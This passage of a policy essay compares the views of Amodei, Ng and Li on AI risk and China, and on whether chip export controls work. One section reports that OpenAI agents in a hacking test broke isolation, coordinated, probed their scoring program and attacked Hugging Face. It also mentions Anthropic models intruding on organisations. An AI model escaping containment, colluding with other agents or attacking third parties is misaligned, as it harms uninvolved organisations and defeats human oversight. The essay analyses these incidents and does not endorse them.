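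Ng opposed the bill too, and accused a prominent backer of having a business interest in helping companies comply. Amodei had mixed feelings. He feared that lawmakers would write a detailed list of precautions before they knew which ones mattered, because Anthropic had made the same mistake with its own safety policy. He wrote in June 2026 that a rigid list could direct 95% of the effort to requirements that turned out to matter little, while missing some of the biggest risks. All three had doubts about SB 1047 in 2024, despite their very different views on extinction.

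Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September and asked Li and other experts for advice on a replacement. She led the work with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which they published in June 2025, makes it difficult to call Li simply a sceptic. They advised legislators to take account of harms that nobody had yet observed, arguing that people don't have to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage. They were unsure whether the most extreme warnings about AI were correct, but wrote that if so, doing nothing would be extremely harmful.

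The authors also found that evidence of models contributing to biological and other weapons, and to loss of control, had grown since the veto. They recommended more transparency, independent risk assessment, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. These recommendations are close to the policy Amodei favoured until the spring of 2026. Anthropic supported SB 53, the transparency law that California passed three months after the report. Amodei also thanked Cuéllar for comments on his June 2026 essay.

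A joint report is weaker evidence of Li's personal beliefs than an article she wrote alone, and it doesn't show how likely she thinks any of these disasters are. But it does show that she was willing to publicly support preparing for them. That doesn't contradict her slogan, because scientists often forecast harms before they occur, as they did with climate change, by combining experiments with an understanding of how something works. On this reading, Li rejects speculation without evidence but accepts preparation when there is some evidence and the possible harm is severe.

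### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when they escaped and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step direction. They obtained some of Hugging Face's data and credentials, although nobody had told them to attack a real company. OpenAI didn't work out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

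METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the program that scored their test worked. Kahn (2026) argues in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* that the attack should make every company rethink how it secures agents.

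Some critics distrusted OpenAI's account. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) describes calls for more detail soon after the announcement. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* cites Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, who thought the companies seemed to be blaming the model. OpenAI's staff designed the test and failed to contain it, so it is fair to insist that people are responsible, but a mistake by the staff doesn't explain why hundreds of agents cooperated to attack a company that had nothing to do with their task.

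The attack is the best evidence so far that developers can lose control of AI systems outside an experiment designed to provoke misbehaviour. The agents needed no consciousness or free will to do it, so Li's point about chatbots offers little reassurance. Ng's test of GPT-4 is no longer very reassuring either, because a model that refuses one terrible command may still take thousands of smaller harmful steps towards a goal. But the agents were in a test that called for hacking, nobody was hurt, and OpenAI regained control. METR's findings don't suggest that the agents were seeking lasting power over anyone. The incident is therefore much stronger evidence for Amodei's claim that models can cause harm in unexpected ways than for predictions of human extinction.

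Ng responded within days in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (July 2026), mostly with his argument that defenders need open models. He blamed excessive guardrails for a commercial model's refusal to analyse records of the attack. He noted that Hugging Face could run the open replacement, China's GLM 5.2, on its own computers without sending sensitive data to another company. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* adds that the companies weren't solely responsible, because the Trump administration had made American companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities before releasing them. Ng wrote soon afterwards, in *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, that his own team had recently had a similar experience.

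In the July letter Ng acknowledged that an autonomous agent had attacked Hugging Face by accident, but he didn't say whether this had changed his mind about loss of control. He wrote that he would rather make sure people use AI responsibly than try to make models safe, because whether AI helps or harms, like a hammer, depends mostly on the person using it. That comparison fits misuse better than it fits this attack, because nobody at OpenAI aimed the agents at Hugging Face. To use such agents responsibly, a developer would have to know what they might do unsupervised, and finding that out is a large part of the safety research that Ng contrasts with responsible use. Li doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the attack.

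### What changed Amodei's mind

The attack was one of Amodei's two reasons for calling for pacing, which means slowing the growth of frontier capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time to understand dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. In September 2026 he wrote that researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk.

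His other reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He feared this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. As evidence, he cited what OpenAI and Anthropic had published about their own work. The companies know that work best, but outsiders can't easily check how much of the progress is due to AI.

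He described the agents at OpenAI as acting like a fanatical group whose members sacrificed themselves for its success, and argued that a more capable group with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also warned other developers not to treat the attack as OpenAI's problem alone. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had disclosed in July that its own models broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests.

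The forecast about the internet is more specific than most of Amodei's warnings, but it goes far beyond what happened in July. The agents broke into one company, whose staff noticed. To hold the whole internet, they would have to get past many defences and keep doing so while governments and companies fought back. The damage also depends on whether defenders improve as quickly as attackers, which Amodei had thought possible in January. A much smaller attack on hospitals or power stations could kill people, so the case for slowing down doesn't depend on the forecast being right.

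The table sets out the three positions as of December 2026.

| | Amodei | Ng | Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| How capable will AI soon be? | Perhaps better than Nobel Prize winners in most fields within a year or two | AGI is decades away | Timeline unknown; she has questioned the term AGI |
| Could people lose control of it? | Yes, though not inevitably; more urgent since summer 2026 | Sees no realistic path to extinction; view of smaller losses of control unknown | Her own estimate is unknown; the report she co-led advises preparing for it |
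| Could it enable mass-casualty attacks? | Yes, above all with biological weapons | Wants models to refuse such requests; estimate of the risk unknown | Her own estimate is unknown; the report takes the risk seriously |
| Could it entrench tyranny? | Yes; he fears the Chinese Communist Party most | Counts concentration of power as a risk; view of permanent tyranny unknown | Worries about surveillance under authoritarian governments; view of permanent tyranny unknown |

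## Whether beliefs about risk explain views on China

Amodei fears a catastrophe from AI and wants a large lead over China, while Ng doubts that a catastrophe is likely and wants open models to spread. This contrast suggests the hypothesis that people who fear a catastrophe want their own country ahead and people who doubt it favour openness. The hypothesis has some logic, because a country can prosper while its rival also has AI if AI is like electricity, but a rival's lead is a threat if AI will decide wars. But a race is dangerous even for the winner if AI might escape its developers, which complicates the hypothesis.

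### How one fear can support opposite policies

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the risk to China if American developers built a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, and failed to control it. The system could take power from both countries, which for China would be no better than American domination. The United States would face the same risk if Chinese developers lost control first.

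Suppose an American rates loss of control of AI as a harm of 100 and a decisive Chinese lead as a harm of 50 (both numbers are invented), and assumes that the lead matters only if people keep control. If *p* is the chance that someone loses control and *q* is the chance that China leads, the expected harm is 100*p* + 50(1 − *p*)*q*. Racing lowers *q* because American companies get further ahead, but raises *p* because they have less time for safety work.

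| | *p* | *q* | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States goes slowly alone | 5% | 40% | 24 |
| It races and gains ground | 10% | 20% | 19 |
| It races and China keeps up | 10% | 40% | 28 |
| Both countries agree to slow down and keep the deal | 5% | 20% | 14.5 |
| Both agree to slow down and China cheats | 5% | 60% | 33.5 |

On these numbers, racing is better than going slowly alone if it gains ground. But someone who thinks loss of control is three times as likely gets totals of 32 for going slowly and 37 for racing, and should prefer to go slowly. Someone who expects AI to be twice as powerful might double both harms, which would double every total but leave their order unchanged. So a person who expects very powerful AI should expect a mistake to do more harm, but that doesn't give them a reason to prefer either policy.

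Which catastrophe a person considers worse matters more. If the American in the example rated a Chinese lead as a harm of only 10, going slowly would lead to less harm than racing (8.8 compared with 11.8). Amodei considers such a lead far worse than that. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," he wrote in January 2026 (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

The case for racing also depends on whether a lead is attainable. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, thinks it is, and in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* he described hardware as America's advantage "for the next several years". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what a country would be leading in. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. If a better model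 doesn't bring military superiority, a country gains less from racing than is assumed in the table.

China may also have other goals. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the government's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through industry and doesn't mention AGI, and that Beijing has not concentrated the country's computing power in one project. This makes a deliberate Chinese attempt at dominance less likely. It is weaker evidence about Chinese companies, because the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and a company can reach the frontier without a national plan.

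A deal appeals only to someone who trusts the other side to keep it. In the example, an American who could gain ground by racing should prefer a deal only if the chance that China keeps it is above about 76%. Amodei was less confident than that. When the host of ChinaTalk mentioned China's climate policy in early 2025, Amodei answered that Beijing had kept some of its commitments but not others, and that he would expect much the same with AI. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, adds that Beijing won't sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place.

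Chip controls appeal to someone with Amodei's combination of beliefs because they could achieve the result of a successful deal without China's consent. If they cut *q* to 20% and American companies don't speed up, the expected harm is again 14.5. This assumes that the controls work and don't make Chinese developers hurry or take more risks.

### Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Hassabis and Wang

Geoffrey Hinton is among the most worried of the field's leaders. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years. The hypothesis predicts that he would want to keep AI from China. Instead, he went to Shanghai in July 2025 and called for countries to share research on how to stop AI from taking over. He didn't expect them to cooperate on cyberattacks or autonomous weapons, where their interests conflict. But he argued that no government wants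 AI to take power from it, so they could work together on that danger, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to avoid nuclear war.

The cooperation Hinton argues for requires little trust between countries. A country that discovers how to keep AI under control has a reason to tell its rivals, because it would also be in danger if they lost control of theirs. Agreeing to slow down requires more trust, since a country that secretly continues can gain an advantage.

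Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, also fears loss of control. In an October 2023 article in the *Journal of Democracy*, he proposed that democracies set up a network of public-interest laboratories to study safe AI and prepare defences against dangerous systems. This resembles Amodei's coalition, but Bengio mainly wanted to defend against an AI that nobody controlled. He has also worked with China as chair of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, whose advisory panel included experts nominated by 30 countries, China among them. That same week he told *The Guardian* that DeepSeek's success meant a closer race, which was usually bad for safety. Amodei drew the same conclusion about close races, but he then called for tighter chip controls.

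LeCun fits the hypothesis well. In June 2023 the BBC reported that he had called the fear of AI taking over the world "preposterously ridiculous". When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, he wrote that open models were overtaking closed ones, and that it was wrong to conclude that China was overtaking the United States. In his view, DeepSeek had built on open research, and others could now build on DeepSeek's work.

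Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed the 2023 statement on extinction. That October he told *The Guardian* that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change, and suggested an international body like the one that assesses climate science. In January 2026 he told CNBC that Chinese models might be only months behind, though he thought their developers had yet to show that they could advance the frontier themselves. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and xAI publicly agreed when Amodei called for pacing in September. Agreeing to slow down doesn't necessarily mean that Hassabis accepts everything in Amodei's essay about China.

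By contrast, Alexandr Wang seems at first to worry little about losing control of AI but very much about losing to China. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper ad telling the president, "America Must Win the AI War." According to Transformer, he had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

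Despite the advertisement, Wang is a poor example of someone who doesn't fear losing control of AI. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. They treated loss of control as a serious danger and argued that an open American bid for AI dominance would lead rivals to sabotage it. A joint paper is weaker evidence of Wang's beliefs than something he wrote alone would be.

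Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist rather than a researcher, worried about China but not about AI deciding to kill people. In a June 2023 essay, he called the idea that it would do so a category error and wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Yet he wanted open-source AI to spread freely, so he seems to have seen openness as a way to win.

| | Puts a lead over China first | Puts openness or cooperation first |
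|---|---|---|
| **Fears loss of control** | Amodei; Wang, judging by the joint paper; Bengio in part | Hinton; Hassabis; Bengio in part |
| **Doubts it** | Andreessen | Ng; LeCun |

The hypothesis predicts that people will fall in the top-left and bottom-right cells. It fails for Hinton and Hassabis, who fear loss of control and want international cooperation, and for Andreessen, who dismisses that fear and wants to beat China. Li doesn't fit clearly into any cell, because her estimate of the danger is unknown. The table covers only a few prominent people, so it can't show how common each combination is. It does show that fear of catastrophe doesn't always lead people to Amodei's policy, and that someone can want to beat China without that fear.

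Beliefs about AI may be a better guide to views on chip controls than to views on China in general. The White House adviser David Sacks says winning means a world that runs on American technology, and he would rather see Chinese AI run on American chips than Chinese chips. His colleague Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If no decisive moment is coming, there is less reason to give up chip sales to delay a rival by a few years.

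By contrast, Transformer reports that short timelines were popular among officials in the Biden administration, which introduced the controls. Jason Matheny, one of the people behind the 2022 rules, had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported two of the research groups that shaped this policy. Even here, the link between beliefs about risk and support for the controls is loose, because the Commerce Department justified the 2022 rules by the chips' military uses, a reason an official could accept without expecting superintelligence.

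### How Amodei's position changed in 2026

Amodei's change of mind is a useful test of whether beliefs about risk explain views on China, because his fear of losing control of AI grew while his company, career and country stayed the same. In early 2025 he expected little from cooperation with China unless there was much stronger evidence of danger. He told ChinaTalk that finding that evidence should be the "number one task" of people who wanted a pause.

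In June 2026 Amodei was still writing mainly about an alliance of democracies. By September OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and AI was speeding up its own development. In his first essay on pacing, Amodei made coordination with authoritarian governments the third step of his plan. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that he still asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again called for the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

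Amodei added cooperation to his position but did not offer to relax the controls in return for a deal. This fits the calculation above. His estimate of *p* had risen, so slowing down and reaching an agreement became more valuable to him, but his opinion of the Chinese government had not improved, so he still wanted to keep *q* low. If greater fear simply made people want a bigger lead, he would have had no reason to add cooperation, and if it simply made them want to stop racing, he might have offered to relax the controls.

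Amodei may also have asked for more cooperation that autumn because more had become possible. Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, were due to meet on 24 September, and KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) said they were expected to discuss AI. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for AI incidents. He had supported talks since at least early 2025, so what changed was his emphasis and urgency. This change is therefore modest evidence that fear of losing control pushes people towards cooperation.

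Bauschard thinks the September essay contradicts itself. When Amodei writes about safety, he warns that AI may escape human control, but when he writes about China, he treats the same AI as an obedient instrument of the state. The two views are consistent if Amodei is unsure which will happen. He can fear Chinese drones if people keep control of AI, and the AI itself if they don't. The expected harm in the example includes both. But the objection does identify a trade-off, because speeding up American AI to reduce the first danger increases the second.

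Amodei also connects the two fears. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he writes that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. If Chinese developers are more careless, a Chinese lead makes both tyranny and loss of control more likely, so fear of losing control becomes a reason to stay ahead of China.

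There is some evidence that Chinese laboratories are less careful than American ones. According to The Decoder (2026), Anthropic found that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published safety evaluations. American government testers found that one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of malicious requests when they used common tricks to get round its safeguards. The 94% figure concerns misuse, though, and a model that obeys criminals may be no more likely than others to act on its own. The most serious known loss of control happened at OpenAI, and Anthropic's own models broke into three organisations. American companies may be more careful, but by Amodei's own account they haven't yet prevented these risks.

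### Commercial interests

Anthropic has an obvious interest in Amodei's policy, because it sells access to closed models and strong Chinese models compete with them at lower prices. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a rival model's strength accounts for 80% to 90% of how much it matters as a competitor, and that whether its weights are open is "mostly" a red herring. If so, limiting the chips that Chinese developers can train on helps Anthropic more than a ban on open weights would. The limits may also leave more chips for American buyers.

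The timing of his second essay attracted suspicion too. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei published the essay 11 days later. Being seen as the responsible company might reassure investors and regulators.

But some of Anthropic's choices have cost it money. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that Anthropic was the only frontier company to refuse service to firms whose majority owners are based in China or other restricted countries, wherever in the world those firms are. Amodei also announced in the November essay that Anthropic would delay training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, though smaller experiments would continue. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei listed his support for chip controls and the refusal to sell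 to Chinese companies among decisions that had hurt the business, but acknowledged that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each.

Comparing companies tests the commercial explanation better than guessing at Amodei's motives does. Like Anthropic, OpenAI sells closed models and faces Chinese competitors, yet Mowshowitz says it has stopped supporting the controls. Selling closed models therefore isn't enough to lead a company to Amodei's position. Commercial interest better explains the position of Nvidia, which sells chips and opposes the controls. Its chief executive has publicly disagreed with calls for a slowdown. A trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also resisted tighter controls.

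Companies have cited the threat from China to argue for many different policies. Transformer describes how Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on facial recognition would help Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen's firm claimed that California's SB 1047 would let China take the lead. Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a huge AGI project and that OpenAI needed billions from the government, and one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. This pattern is a good reason to distrust the argument when a company uses it to ask for money or lighter rules, but a weaker reason to distrust Amodei, who asks for stricter rules on his own company as well as on China.

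Competition can also stop people from acting on their beliefs. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Fortune (2026) that he believed the heads of the main AI companies all wanted to "disarm". No company could do so alone, he said, because competitors would take its place and investors would remove its chief executive. If he is right, a company's decision to keep racing is weak evidence of how much its leader fears the result.

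Ng's investment fund would gain from light regulation and from cheap open models that its start-ups can build on. But in 2015, about three years before he launched the fund, he compared fears of AI to worries about overpopulation on Mars, so the fund can't be the source of his doubts about the danger. It might still make him slower to change his mind. He was also working for Baidu at the time, and an AI company has its own reasons to play down danger.

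Similarly, Li had campaigned for public computing and defended international science years before she started World Labs in 2024. Her company may better explain the newer national-security argument for world models in the 2026 brief, though she was only one of the brief's nine authors.

### Careers and family history

Amodei and Ng both worked for Baidu and came to opposite conclusions about China. Ng worked with Chinese engineers for longer, which may have made him more likely to see them as talented competitors than as part of a hostile state. But he hasn't said that it did, and Amodei's concern has always been with China's government, not its engineers.

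Family history explains views on China no better than beliefs about risk do. Li moved from China to the United States as a teenager and has said little against the Chinese government. Wang's parents also came from China, and he became one of the best-known American advocates of beating it. He grew up in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where both his parents were physicists in the national laboratories, according to ChinaTalk's *Scale’s Alex Wang on the US-China AI Race*. Growing up in the town where the atomic bomb was built might lead someone to think of technology in terms of national defence, or to campaign for arms control, as several of the bomb's designers did.

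Biography may explain more about which dangers and benefits each person notices. Amodei started as a biologist, and he fears engineered diseases more than other weapons that individuals could make with AI. His father died of an illness that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early cancer. He says both made him impatient to see AI's medical benefits, and they help explain why he wants to slow AI down but not stop it. These experiences didn't require him to take a hard line on China.

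The three Turing Award winners show why we shouldn't read too much into careers. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun worked on the same ideas for decades, and LeCun was once a researcher in Hinton's group, yet they disagree completely about whether AI might take over. Their employers may have influenced their views somewhat. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks, while LeCun then worked for Meta, which was publishing open models. Bengio, who spent his career mainly at a university, sided with Hinton.

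### Views about states

People's views on AI also draw on their general beliefs about how governments behave. Amodei believes that rules work where someone can enforce them. He told ChinaTalk that American AI companies can compete on safety because a law can bind all of them, and because even the threat of a law makes careless companies behave better. He saw nothing that could bind the United States and China in the same way. This explains why he wants both regulation at home and chip controls abroad, which fear of AI alone doesn't explain. He also told ChinaTalk that, well before he said so in public, he believed the United States must stay ahead of China.

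Amodei's view is partly about power, but he also distrusts China's government because it is autocratic. In September 2026 he told CBS that he had "a hawkish position on China". *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) mocks the remark as the words of an aspiring diplomat. But a government that represses its own people isn't necessarily aggressive abroad. To infer aggression abroad from repression at home, Amodei relies on his expectation that AI will make conquest much easier.

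Someone with an equally bleak view of states can still favour cooperation. Hinton assumes that governments act out of self-interest and expects them to cooperate against an AI takeover for that reason. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) reason similarly about Beijing. They think rivalry with Washington probably led Beijing to reject a slowdown that September, and that it might change its position once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

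Li and Ng start from what countries can gain from each other. In 2017 Li expected a breakthrough anywhere to help people everywhere, and Ng thinks open models benefit every country that builds on them. Neither has explained in detail how to deal with a government that uses those benefits for war or repression. They may see no need to, because neither shares Amodei's expectation that AI will soon be powerful enough to make one government's victory permanent. Their views about how countries deal with each other and about how powerful AI will become support each other, and it is hard to tell which came first.

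Amodei's beliefs about AI risk are easier to separate from his view of the Chinese Communist Party. He learned something about AI from the events of summer 2026, but little about the party. Afterwards he asked for more cooperation but still supported the chip controls, which suggests that his support for them rests largely on his view of the party.

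## Whether chip controls keep China behind

Distrust of the Chinese Communist Party is a reason to support chip controls only if the controls work. In January 2025 Amodei claimed that the most powerful AI would need millions of chips, and that well-enforced export controls were "the only thing" that could stop China from getting them. He could be wrong about how many chips such AI needs, or about China's ability to make, smuggle or rent them.

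### The cost of DeepSeek's V3

DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million on computation to train V3, the model on which it built R1. The company's success seemed to show that frontier AI needs fewer chips than Amodei thought. Amodei replied with a calculation meant to show that V3's low cost was about what people should have expected.

Amodei compared DeepSeek's V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months earlier for "a few $10M's". He estimated that costs fall about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost three to four times less. He put V3 about twofold behind Sonnet on the scaling curve, which means that a developer could match V3 with half the computation needed for a model of Sonnet's quality. Combining the fourfold and twofold reductions gives an expected cost about eight times lower than Sonnet's. If Sonnet cost $30 million,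 the trend predicts $3.75 million for V3, which is less than DeepSeek spent. If Sonnet cost $48 million, the trend predicts $6 million, which matches DeepSeek's spending.

Amodei says the fourfold rate is a guess. His team measured 1.68 times a year in 2020, but that figure left out better hardware, and he thinks progress has sped up since. At the older rate, V3 should have cost only 3.4 times less than Sonnet, or about $9 million if Sonnet cost $30 million, and DeepSeek would have beaten the trend comfortably. He also assumed a twofold difference in quality, which he considered generous to DeepSeek. He would not give Sonnet's exact cost, so nobody outside Anthropic can complete the calculation. He accepted DeepSeek's $6 million figure but noted that outsiders can't check how much text the company used.

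The $6 million paid for one training run of DeepSeek's V3, not for the experiments that led to it. Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion, and guessed that the major American developers had only two or three times as many. V3 is therefore weak evidence that chips don't matter. Nor does it show much about whether the controls were working, because Amodei wrote that DeepSeek didn't have much less to work with than its American competitors. He expected the controls to matter more for the next generation of data centres.

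### How many chips Huawei can make

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic wrote that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures come from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which Chris McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. He multiplied the performance of each chip, taken from the two companies' published plans, by the number of chips he expected them to make. Nvidia's best chip was already about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and he expected the gap to grow to 17 times by late 2027.

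Huawei's production is harder to estimate than its chips' performance. The 4% and 2% figures assume that Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, an assumption McGuire considered very aggressive. In his middle case, Huawei makes half as many, and its share starts below 3% and falls to 1% by 2027. McGuire and Anthropic both argue for the controls, but Anthropic used the figures more favorable to China.

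Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, got a similar result in 2026 by a different method. It estimated how much high-bandwidth memory Huawei could obtain, because its researchers think a shortage of this memory limits how many chips Huawei can finish. They expected Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, with the power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's total computing power would then be just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of their range. They also estimated that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, the number McGuire had used as his high case. Huawei may therefore be making more chips than most analysts expected in 2025 and still be far behind Nvidia.

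Chinese factories can supply high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000 of those 1.5 million chips. Huawei is fitting half of the chips with slower memory, and most of the rest depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Chinese memory production grows 18-fold by the end of 2030, Huawei's output that year would be only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

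Other analysts are more optimistic about China. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, calculates that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could make tens of millions of Huawei's processor dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. A die is the piece of silicon that does the computing, and it is of limited use without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory placed beside it. *Escape Velocity*, an analysis by the consultancy Futurum, puts China one generation behind in this memory, while Epoch AI puts it two behind. If Futurum is right, the memory shortage may end sooner.

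All these comparisons use manufacturers' stated performance, and Huawei's chips probably do worse in practice. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found Huawei's 910C only 60% as good as an H100. Epoch AI says that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but went back to Nvidia after failing to complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers helping. Huawei compares better on memory bandwidth, which often matters more than calculating speed when a model is answering users. By that measure, its output using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory would be about 3% of Nvidia's in 2028.

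### Smuggled chips and rented data centres

Chinese developers don't rely only on Huawei. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the total computing power available to them, measured in H100s.

| Source of computing power | Central estimate, in H100s | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
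| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the computing power that the leading chip designers had supplied worldwide, which was equivalent to 20 million H100s. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts China's share at about 15% and that of all other countries except the United States at 10%, which leaves 75% for the United States.

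A companion article from ChinaTalk also arrived at 2.8 million, by working backwards from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models. This agreement gives only limited support to the figure, because the result depends on how much of their capacity companies are assumed to use. The calculation starts from a minimum of about 558,000 H100s and assumes that companies use only 20% of their total capacity. If they use 40%, the answer is 1.4 million.

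For smuggling alone, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers counted nearly 300,000 in cases that prosecutors and journalists had described. About half of these come from one case, in which US prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. They then assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, a rate based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. They made a second estimate by multiplying the likely number of dealers in China by what each might sell. The 660,000 is a weighted blend of the two results, which were about 530,000 and 700,000. The range is wide mainly because the true detection rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

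Amodei wrote in 2025 that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. At the prices in the Supermicro case, chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s would cost nearly $12 billion. Smugglers may therefore have passed the $10 billion mark within about two years, although investigators uncovered a good part of the trade.

Renting chips may be a bigger gap in the controls than smuggling, but it is also the hardest to measure. ChinaTalk's estimate depends heavily on one group of data centres that Oracle runs for ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, in Johor, Malaysia. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60% to China's computing power. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can train large models on rented chips, because sending data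 over such long distances causes delays, but this should matter little if the whole training run takes place inside one data centre. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their flagship models in Southeast Asia.

The US government's November 2026 rule on remote access is meant to close this gap. Anthropic had claimed that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, a forecast it attributes to "one study" that it doesn't name in the text. On the AI Futures Project's shares, the current advantage is about five to one. Without the smuggled and rented chips in ChinaTalk's count, China would have the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s, roughly an eleventh of the American total. The claim is therefore plausible, although the study may have reached its figure differently.

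Legal sales could change the balance more quickly than smuggling. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that, counting only chips made in 2026, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China if there were no exports or smuggling. Unlimited sales of Nvidia's H200 would reduce that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The US government capped sales, but CNAS (2026), a security think tank, calculated that the cap allowed almost 900,000 chips, more than twice what Chinese factories would make that year.

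### Money and Beijing's import limits

China has fewer chips partly because of export controls and partly because its companies spend less. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies pay about 60% more for computing power than they would without the controls. It also cites reports that they spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025. If both figures are right, Chinese companies got about a sixth as much computing power for their money as American companies did. At American prices they would have got a quarter as much, so most of the gap comes from lower spending.

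McGuire says Chinese companies spend little because the controls leave them few good chips to buy. This is probably part of the reason, but Anthropic also says Chinese developers lack the revenue and capital to pay for enough computing power, which would limit them even if Nvidia could sell them any chip. If so, lifting the controls would narrow the gap but not close it.

China's own government has also kept chips out of the country. When it restricted imports of the H20 in 2025, McGuire thought this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. The United States then allowed sales of the H200, but in late 2026 about 600,000 of them were still in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, possibly because Beijing was still bargaining. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so those chips had roughly two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expected Huawei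 to produce that year.

### Why Chinese models are still close

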